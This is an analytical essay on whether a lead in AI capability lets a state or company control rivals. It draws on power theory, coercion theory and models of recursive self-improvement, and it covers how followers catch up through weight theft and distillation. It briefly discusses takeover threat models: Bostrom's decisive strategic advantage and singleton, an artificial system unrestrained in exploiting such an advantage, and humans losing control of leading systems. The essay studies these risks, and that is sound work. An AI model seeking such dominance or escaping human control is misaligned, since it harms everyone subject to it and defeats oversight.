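# Whether a large lead in AI capability gives control over rivals and other actors

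## What an AI lead is and what counts as control

An AI capability lead is the gap, in months or in performance, between the best AI systems one actor can use and the best its rivals can use. Over the past decade or so, several writers on AI have argued that a large enough lead would let a state or company decide what everyone else does. Political scientists know this kind of argument well, because states with far more of some resource than their opponents often fail to get their way. In 1968 North Korea, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the *Pueblo*, a US Navy intelligence ship, despite the United States' huge nuclear arsenal. David Baldwin concluded from this case in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that planes loaded with nuclear weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack but be irrelevant to rescuing a ship at short notice.

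### Power, influence and control

Most work on the subject starts from political scientist Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Whether A has power therefore depends on what B would have done without A. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes drivers turn at a junction where most normally go straight does have power over them.

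Dahl turned the idea into a measure. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does some thing *x* if A performs an act *w*, and *p*₂ the probability that B does *x* if A does not perform it. The amount of A's power, for that act and that response, is then

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

In Dahl's example, a teacher asks a student to read a book over the holidays, and the chance that he reads it stays at 1 in 100, so *M* is 0. When the teacher then threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so *M* is 0.98. *M* is negative when a request makes the action less likely, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the son reliably responds by going swimming.

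The measure applies directly to AI. Suppose a leading state demands that a rival stop training a new model, and the rival stops. If the rival had a 70% chance of stopping anyway, perhaps because it lacked chips, and the demand raised that chance to 75%, the leader's power in the matter was 0.05, however large its lead. The figures are invented, but in real cases too, anyone who infers the leader's power only from the rival's apparent obedience can overestimate it.

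Dahl also separated the base of power, meaning the resources an actor can draw on, from the means of exploiting them, such as threats and promises. An AI lead is a base, and a base has no effect until an actor uses it. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, Nicholas Kitchen (2026) compares such resources to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make someone drunk only if someone drinks it. He also warns against equating power with its successful exercise. The United States failed in Vietnam, yet few people would call it the less powerful side in the 1960s. So one failure does not prove a lead worthless, though it lowers the estimate of what the lead can do in similar situations.

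Dahl and Baldwin both used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, but both allowed that other purposes call for a distinction, and it helps to make one for AI. Influence means changing what another actor would otherwise have done. Control means either reliably influencing another actor on matters it cares about, or being able to determine outcomes whatever it does. In Dahl's notation, control over an actor means an *M* close to 1 on questions where the actor would much rather refuse.

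Baldwin's own contribution was to insist that a statement about power specify, or at least imply, its scope and domain, meaning who can get whom to do what. He thought this essential because political resources are hard to convert into one another. The owner of an oil field can easily turn it into a factory, but a state that can deter an atomic attack cannot trade that ability for the leadership of the Third World. Some resources even become liabilities in the wrong setting. Baldwin remarks that threatening the voters of New Haven with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in a mayoral election. He thought that when a strong state fails, it more often "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that its resources were wrong for the task. Observers tend to conclude instead that it used good resources poorly.

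An AI lead would arguably be easier to convert than a nuclear arsenal. Baldwin ranked money, time and information among the more convertible resources, and a system that could do most kinds of intellectual work would seem to belong with them. But he also held that no political resource is nearly as convertible as money. Much of the dispute over AI leads is about whether advanced AI would be the exception.

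What counts as power also depends on what is being controlled. Jeffrey Hart (1976), in *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations*, distinguished control over resources, control over actors, and control over events and outcomes. In AI, control over resources is measured by chips, models and benchmark scores, which are what people usually have in mind when they ask who is ahead. Control over actors means getting a rival government or company to do as the leader asks. Control over outcomes means determining what happens in the end, such as whether anyone else ever builds a comparable system. Hart preferred to measure outcomes, partly because this allows for interdependence and collective action. For example, members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, could afford to raise prices together but not alone.

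In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, William Riker compares Dahl's definition of power with another, in which power is essentially the ability to restrict outcomes. An actor could have a great deal of this ability without ever getting anyone to obey.

### Brute force, coercion and compellence

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which is taking what you want, from coercion, which is making someone give it to you. Brute force has to overcome an opponent's strength, regardless of what he wants. Coercion depends on what he wants, so the coercer needs to know what the opponent treasures and fears, and the opponent needs to believe that giving way will spare him the harm. A cyberattack that wrecks a rival's data centre is brute force, but the same attack is coercion if the attacker offers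 to stop once the rival signs an agreement.

Schelling wrote that brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". It can expel, disarm, confine and exterminate people, but in his example it cannot lead a horse to water, only drag it there. Police officers use painful holds to make a prisoner walk to jail because that is easier than carrying him. On this view, an AI leader could destroy a rival's laboratories without anyone's consent, but would need some cooperation to run the rival's factories or to keep its scientists from starting again in secret. Advanced AI might extend what brute force can achieve if machines could do the work that unwilling people refuse to do and watch the people who might resist.

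Schelling also observed that opposing strengths can cancel each other, while one side's power to hurt is typically not reduced by the other side's power to hurt. Two states can each do the other terrible damage, even though their armies cannot both win. An AI leader might therefore be able to defeat every force a rival fields and still be vulnerable to serious harm from that rival.

In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling divided coercion into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence uses a threat to keep an adversary from starting something, while compellence uses a threat to make the adversary do something. A state using deterrence can set up its threat, for example by laying a minefield, and then wait indefinitely. A state using compellence usually has to move first and keep up pressure that it can itself tolerate. It also has to set a deadline, say how far the other side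 must go, and give a believable assurance that compliance will end the matter, because a state that withdraws one mile under threat has reason to expect a demand for a second.

Telling a country with no advanced AI programme not to begin one is deterrence, while telling a country that has one to shut it down is compellence. Strong states often fail at compellence, even against much weaker ones. It looks especially hard here to assure a rival that complying won't lead to further demands, because the rival knows that a leader whose advantage grows every month will be better placed to make them.

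Brute force, deterrence and compellence are easy to confuse. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, says the US Joint Chiefs' doctrine has used the language of coercion theory in ways that ranged from problematic to simply wrong. Talk of "winning" an AI race, or of "dominance", tends to blur the differences between the three.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition of the term as technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a related idea, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could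 prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain.

Domination is a very high bar. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it may take far more than the ability to destroy, and that a technology sufficient to rule the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Schelling's distinction explains part of the difference between destroying and ruling, since ruling a society normally requires a good deal of cooperation from its members, which destroying it does not.

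In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too broad to apply to particular cases and proposes a narrower test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. It need not lead a world government. Pimpale argues that an actor that keeps advancing while all others stand still will eventually dominate them. That may be right, but it could take a long time. When an actor first passes the test, it controls other people's technology but may have little say over their borders, trade or form of government.

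The test is harder to pass if an actor must also be willing to use its advantage. Pimpale gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few, which a terrorist group might regard as a usable means of domination but a democracy could not. He also recalls the early Cold War, when some senior American officers favoured a preventive war on the Soviet Union but Eisenhower balked at the expected number of dead. Bostrom keeps the advantage separate from the willingness to use it, since he thinks, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, that many of the factors that hold humans back from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to an artificial system. For states and companies, though, Pimpale seems right to count will, because a threat compels no one if nobody expects it to be carried out.

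### The premises of the claim

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. They break it into three steps: automated AI research makes the lead insurmountable, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, and the advantage neutralises opponents. Treating the rivals' response as a separate step gives the claim four premises.

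1. The lead persists for long enough to be of use.
2. It yields superior military, economic, technical or persuasive means.
3. Rivals can neither stop the leader from using those means nor punish it for doing so.
4. The means produce obedience, or make obedience unnecessary.

Bostrom's version of the claim depends heavily on a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to reach this stage leaves the others far behind. Pimpale thinks current methods point to a takeoff over months or years, with several projects advancing at once, which would make a decisive advantage less likely.

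The fullest recent argument that a lead in AI could be decisive is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He expects a lead in algorithms to be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, provided that American laboratories stop China from stealing their secrets, which he thought they were failing to do. He expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which he puts 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as decisive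 an advantage, and that a few months might be enough if the takeoff is sufficiently rapid.

He argues that even nuclear powers would be vulnerable. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage missile forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. To secure obedience, he proposes that once it is clear the United States will win, it offer China and other adversaries non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, they would accept non-proliferation and safety rules.

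The Gulf War supports the premise about superior means better than the one about obedience. The coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, an aim that brute force could achieve, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more hedged version of the claim in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He recommends an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI. As Mateusz quotes him, the coalition would hold "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries in exchange for their support. Amadori and colleagues cite his statement that the democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". Amodei relies on inducement more openly than Aschenbrenner does, and inducement only works on governments that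 want what the coalition offers.

Each of the four premises can fail while the others hold. A rival may steal the model and end the lead. A lasting lead may still produce too few weapons in time, because weapons need factories and field tests as well as designs. A rival facing superior weapons may keep enough surviving missiles, or enough saboteurs, to make using those weapons too dangerous. And people may still refuse to do what a leader wants, even if nobody can stop that leader. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This calculation may somewhat understate the chance of control, since a leader could try several routes and needs only one to work. An enormous lead would also raise all four probabilities.

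### The prize and the danger

Whether the premises hold matters beyond the rivalry between states, because if a lead gives control over everybody else, whoever directs the leading project gets that control, with no outside power left to check it. Mateusz cites *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, which argues that the assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence also imply its dangers, including a concentration of power that could erode the democracy the race was meant to protect. Aschenbrenner sees this danger in the case of a dictator, whose robot soldiers and police would end coups and popular revolts, but he hopes that the American constitutional tradition would restrain an American winner.

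If the claim is false, a lead is worth less, but the danger does not fall by as much. Mateusz describes a race in which neither side gains a decisive advantage and both end up in something like the nuclear stand-off, with more destructive weapons than before. A lead far too small to subdue a nuclear-armed rival might also be enough for a small group to seize power in its own country, using AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials a coup would normally need.

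## How an AI lead grows, lasts or disappears

An AI lead matters only if it lasts long enough for its holder to use it. The main reason to expect it to last is that AI systems help build better ones. Companies use their AI systems to write code, run experiments and choose what to try next, so the company with the best AI should also improve its AI fastest, and a head start of a few months could grow into a large gap in capability. But followers learn from leaders in several ways, some of them illegal, and copying is often easier than inventing.

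### The feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of the loop. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so if efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Better algorithms make the next model more capable, that model does more of the research, and the research produces still better algorithms.

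The strength of the loop depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. Let *c* be the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and *r* the response of the rate of discovery to capability. Let *s* be the direct response of the rate of discovery to the existing stock of algorithms, which may be low because researchers find the easy ideas first. The total feedback is

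*E* = *s* + *r* × *c*

If the numbers of researchers and chips stay constant and *E* is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero as the algorithms improve. If *E* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *E* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. For example, the invented figures *s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5 give an *E* of 0.8. If *r* doubled because AI became more useful to researchers, *E* would rise to 1.1.

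So even fully automated research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off, but it may not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *s* has been well below 1, and firms have needed more and more research effort just to keep growth steady. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up in calendar time while each improvement takes more work, provided that enough people or machines work in parallel and share what they find.

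### What a fixed lag is worth

Suppose a follower moves along exactly the same path as the leader, but a time *L* later. At time *t* the leader has capability *A*(*t*), and the follower has what the leader had earlier, *A*(*t* − *L*). The leader's advantage is the ratio of the two. Under exponential growth with a doubling time *d*, this is

*A*(*t*) / *A*(*t* − *L*) = 2^(*L*/*d*)

If capability doubles at a steady rate and the follower's lag in time is fixed, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's stays constant. For example, if capability doubles every four months and the follower stays six months behind, the leader remains 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable.

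Self-sustaining acceleration gives a different result. A simple case is hyperbolic growth, *A* = *C*/(*T* − *t*), where *C* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. Here *E* is 2, and the ratio is

(*T* − *t* + *L*) / (*T* − *t*) = 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*)

For a lag of six months, the two kinds of growth compare as follows.

| Time left before *T* | Leader's advantage, exponential | Leader's advantage, hyperbolic |
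|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.8 | 1.25 |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2 |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 2.8 | 11 |

In the hyperbolic case the follower stays six months behind the leader, but six months comes to contain far more progress. If *E* is below 1, the same lag gives the leader a shrinking proportional advantage. For example, if capability grows with the square of the time since the start (an *E* of 0.5), a six-month lead makes the leader 1.8 times as capable as the follower after two years, but only 1.1 times as capable after ten.

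These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. No real quantity becomes infinite, so actual growth must fall below the hyperbolic curve before *T*, and most of the leader's advantage appears in the last few weeks, where the formula is least reliable. If the leader then reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches it six months later and the ratio returns to 1. So even in the case that favours the leader most, a fixed lag gives a temporary advantage, and the leader has roughly the length of the lag to make it permanent.

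Cunningham and colleagues describe several things that could slow progress early. Researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, good data, or human judgement about which ideas to pursue. AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that a model needs. If two necessary processes have efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂ and the resources they use add up, then 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂, and the whole can never be more efficient than the first process, however much AI improves the second. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Other new algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a company that invents them may have to wait for more chips. This would also set a follower apart from the leader, because a follower that export controls have cut off from the best chips would no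 longer progress along the same curve.

The acceleration might also be narrow. Progress is likely to be fastest on tasks that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. A company with an elevenfold lead in finding better algorithms might have a much smaller lead in the harder-to-check work that matters to governments.

### How strong the loop is now

AI laboratories report large effects from using AI in their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these reports. Anthropic staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It reports that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models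 of 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Lines of code measure activity, and OpenAI's figure measures spending. People also misjudge their own productivity. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested experienced programmers and found that AI tools made them less productive. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure of four.

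Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether gains like these are large enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, which puts the return to research at about 1. From data on past models, they estimate that capability responds to algorithmic efficiency with an elasticity of about 6.5. If *x* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point, the loop sustains itself when

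1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, or *x* > 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain per point, they take the fourfold gain at face value and assume that AI gave researchers no net help in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9%, less than the required 15%.

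This conclusion could easily be reversed. The fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, so the true gain per point could be well under 9%. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and later points may have brought more than earlier ones. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each would have brought about 19%. The threshold could also be lower. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one estimate they list, instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% with everything else unchanged. They think that the return to capability has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Among forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029.

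Even if AI models greatly speed up the research that produces better models, the gap between companies won't necessarily widen. A follower that can rent or download a coding model nearly as good as the leader's presumably gets much of the same help with its research. The gap grows mainly when the leader keeps its best systems and ideas to itself.

### Kokotajlo on slow takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one AI project could pull far enough ahead to gain such an advantage even if AI develops gradually and many projects share ideas. Many people had concluded otherwise because Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage relied on a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo assumes that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in that era could have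 taken over the world. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years, which technology companies often have.

Kokotajlo argued that a single project could get ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. Every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead, even if the others together discover far more. If having more ideas also makes a project discover new ones faster, its lead grows. He thought a company could keep secrets for a few years more easily than a whole economy could for decades. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb even with spies in the Manhattan Project. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such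 a world at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars, like the lead in ideas, grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public sources, which its rival can also use, the lead in ideas grows only slightly and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas in a field that produces 100 a year, which gives it a one-year lead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same secrets give it a lead of about five weeks.

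This undermines the assumption of a fixed lag, which produced the elevenfold advantage above. The lag stays fixed if each project relies on its own ideas, but if they share most of their progress, it shrinks as growth accelerates. The shrinking lag can then cancel out the effect of faster growth on the leader's advantage. For example, if the lag shrinks in proportion to the time left before *T*, from six months when two years remain to less than five days when 18 days remain, the leader's advantage stays at 1.25 throughout.

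Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible. He thought a small lead in time would be enough in a fast-moving world, and that a corporation doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably get one. But he now thought that wherever progress is widely shared, a strong force automatically works against a decisive lead.

### How followers catch up

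Published research is the simplest way to share progress, and a leader can stop publishing its own. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point. Followers would still learn from universities and from one another.

Staff take ideas with them when they move, and even a few people can transfer a lot of knowledge. The chief executive of the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned from the United States. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, and 87 of them were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as US ones and have less computing power. Qian says more talent moves from China to the United States than the other way.

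Theft could close a gap much faster. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) refers to a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. It reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that reaching level four or five would take far more than a few months of quick fixes. This evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and security may have improved since. A thief also needs enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skill to improve it, or it will start to fall behind again after catching up.

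Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another. It requires no break-in, because the follower can query a model that the leader sells. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. American companies have responded by hiding their models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that is especially useful to an imitator. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek is now struggling with these defences.

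A follower can distil only what the leader makes available. A leader could prevent distillation completely by keeping its best model for internal use, but would then give up the revenue that pays for the next model. Kokotajlo thought that investors, a parent company or a government would cover the cost for about five years.

Companies also give their models away. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it, and no one can recall it afterwards. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that such models were three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware. The strongest of them are Chinese, so they would still be available if American companies stopped sharing their own weights. Governments and companies with no frontier laboratory can therefore stay within months of the leaders, if they have the chips to run the models.

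### How large the gap is

Estimates of the American lead over China run from almost nothing to nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of yardstick. One of the more careful measurements is by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model *i* has ability θ*ᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty δ*ⱼ*, the model succeeds with probability

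*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and compared the best American and Chinese models over time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. It scored 800 points, against 1,260 for the newer GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds.

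DeepSeek's own results make V4 look about as capable as American models that were only two months old, but CAISI's tests differ from DeepSeek's. V4 came within a few points of GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has not published, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%, and on a set of hacking challenges it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or not, so unpublished ones are probably better evidence. CAISI also committed to its tests in advance, although it is part of the US government, which is competing with China. Even DeepSeek's own technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

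Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap on benchmark scores fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) relies on an earlier fall, from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, to argue that AI leads do not last. But percentage gaps shrink automatically as models approach full marks. Under CAISI's formula, two models whose abilities differ by 1 succeed 50% and 73% of the time on a task whose difficulty equals the weaker model's ability. Once both have improved by 3, they succeed on the same task 95% and 98% of the time, although their abilities still differ by 1.

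Rankings also swing with each release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only three points behind the best American model in late October, South Korea's *Electronic Times* reported (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). The article also reported that DeepSeek came second overall in an evaluation of cybersecurity skills, a field in which CAISI had found it far behind in the spring. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, so the 3-point and 18-point gaps are not directly comparable, but American companies had also released stronger models.

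Measurements in months are steadier. CAISI found that the best American models tended to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months as access to chips and distillation tightens. On these figures, China's lag is fairly steady, as the exponential case assumes, which leaves the leader with a constant advantage. These comparisons cover only released models, so a company using a much stronger system internally would be further ahead than they show. Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies, most of which also rank above the best Chinese model, so any one company's lead is much smaller than that of the United States.

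### How far ahead is far enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead over China how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that it would have to be very large, because AI may improve too smoothly for a small lead to be decisive. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They say people who favour a race seem to imagine that at some level of capability, an AI system gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone even one level below.

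They also doubt that anyone could get 15 levels ahead. If each advance takes more computing power and data than the last, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up, and followers can also distil or steal the leader's models. A rival that feared being left behind might resort to sabotage. They admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI-designed algorithms might bring gains that do not diminish, and companies might learn to protect their model weights. Their view is close to Kokotajlo's revised one, although they do not discuss his essay.

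Their answer to the feedback argument is that an intelligence explosion would make humans more likely to lose control of the leading systems, in which case no state or company would hold the advantage. This is a reason to doubt that the leader would benefit from a large gap, though it does not show that the gap would stay small. The reason gets stronger as the lag becomes more valuable. On the hyperbolic curve, a leader six months ahead gets most of its advantage in the last few weeks, when it would have the least time to check whether its newest systems still did what it wanted.

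## Turning an AI lead into military superiority

A state whose AI is eight months ahead of its rivals' still has to turn that lead into a better army. It has to discover something of military use, design a weapon or a way of fighting around the discovery, test it, produce it in quantity, train people to use it, revise its doctrine (its forces' agreed methods of fighting) and deliver the result to units in the field. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

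### From a model to a fielded force

Discovery and design consist largely of thinking and calculation, so a better model helps with them directly. Testing requires prototypes and firing ranges, production requires factories, materials and electricity, and training takes up soldiers' time. If step *i* normally takes a time *tᵢ* and AI makes it *sᵢ* times faster, the whole path takes

*T* = *t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + *t*₃/*s*₃ + …

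In an invented example, a new missile takes ten years: two for research, two for design, two for testing, three to build up production and one to train crews. If AI makes research and design ten times faster, the missile is ready in 6.4 years, and even if they took no time, the remaining steps would still take six years.

An army can skip most of the physical steps when it adds new software to equipment it already owns. The US Defense Department has ordered its staff to integrate commercial AI models within thirty days of public release, as Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute writes for West Point's Modern War Institute. But a ship that has lost its connection can't use a model that runs in a distant data centre. Units in combat need models that run on small local machines with little power, and someone has to adapt each new model to that hardware. The Cipher Brief, a national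 security publication, reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build them into weapons or sensors.

Organisational delays may be longer than technical ones. In an interview for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that can't assimilate AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure places to run, clear rules about who may authorise what, and connections to older systems that weren't designed to work with them.

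People who can adapt a general model to a particular military problem are also scarce. Dotterrer was in the first group of officers the US Army trained in machine learning for this purpose. He reports that these officers are promoted less often than their peers because the four-year programme makes them miss assignments that promotion boards expect. Their skills don't spread through published papers as algorithms do, so an army that keeps them may have a more lasting advantage than one that merely gets the best model first.

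The Cipher Brief concludes that an American lead of three to seven months is effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That doesn't quite follow. With *L* again as the follower's lag in AI, let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the times that the leader and the follower need to turn a given AI capability into a fielded one. The leader then has the fielded capability to itself for

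*W* = *L* + *C*₂ − *C*₁

A modest difference in how quickly two armies adopt AI can outweigh the whole lead in AI. If the follower is seven months behind and both armies take three years to adopt a new capability, the leader fields it seven months before its rival. But if the follower needs only two years, it fields the capability five months before the leader.

A seven-month lead may not matter much either. A factory that makes 1,000 drones a month would have made 7,000 before its rival produced one. Those drones could win a battle, but probably not a long war between great powers.

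Dotterrer thinks that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins commercial technology firms to military procurement, is designed to shorten the path from invention to use. It is uncertain whether the policy makes *C*₂ shorter than *C*₁, and neither he nor The Cipher Brief measures how long either army takes to put an invention to use.

### Using the window before rivals catch up

Jim Mitre, who has edited RAND's work on advanced AI and international security, argues in *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States should concentrate on this conversion time. He expects militarily important discoveries to spread from cybersecurity into biology, codebreaking, electronic warfare and materials science. He thinks private firms and academics using commercial models will make most of them and that the results will quickly reach America's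 rivals, so the government has only a short time to build a lasting advantage. Mitre therefore wants a "conversion machine", meaning institutions that can anticipate and assess breakthroughs, then develop and deploy new capabilities before rivals do.

If researchers publish a discovery, *L* may be close to zero, and the leader's advantage then depends entirely on turning the discovery into military capability faster than its rivals. Mitre's advice is therefore sensible, but a lead in models is little guarantee of military superiority.

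Some obstacles that slow a leader down also protect its lead afterwards. Dotterrer points out that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, yet only nine states have built a nuclear weapon, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are hard to get. An AI-designed weapon that needed rare materials or an unusual factory would take longer to field than software, but rivals would also take longer to copy it.

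Mitre also aims for less than domination. He wants the AI lead to improve American competitiveness, resilience and deterrence, none of which requires a rival to obey the United States.

### What intelligence and speed can win in battle

Political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, would give its owner easy victories over a capable enemy. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger considers better decisions separately from faster ones.

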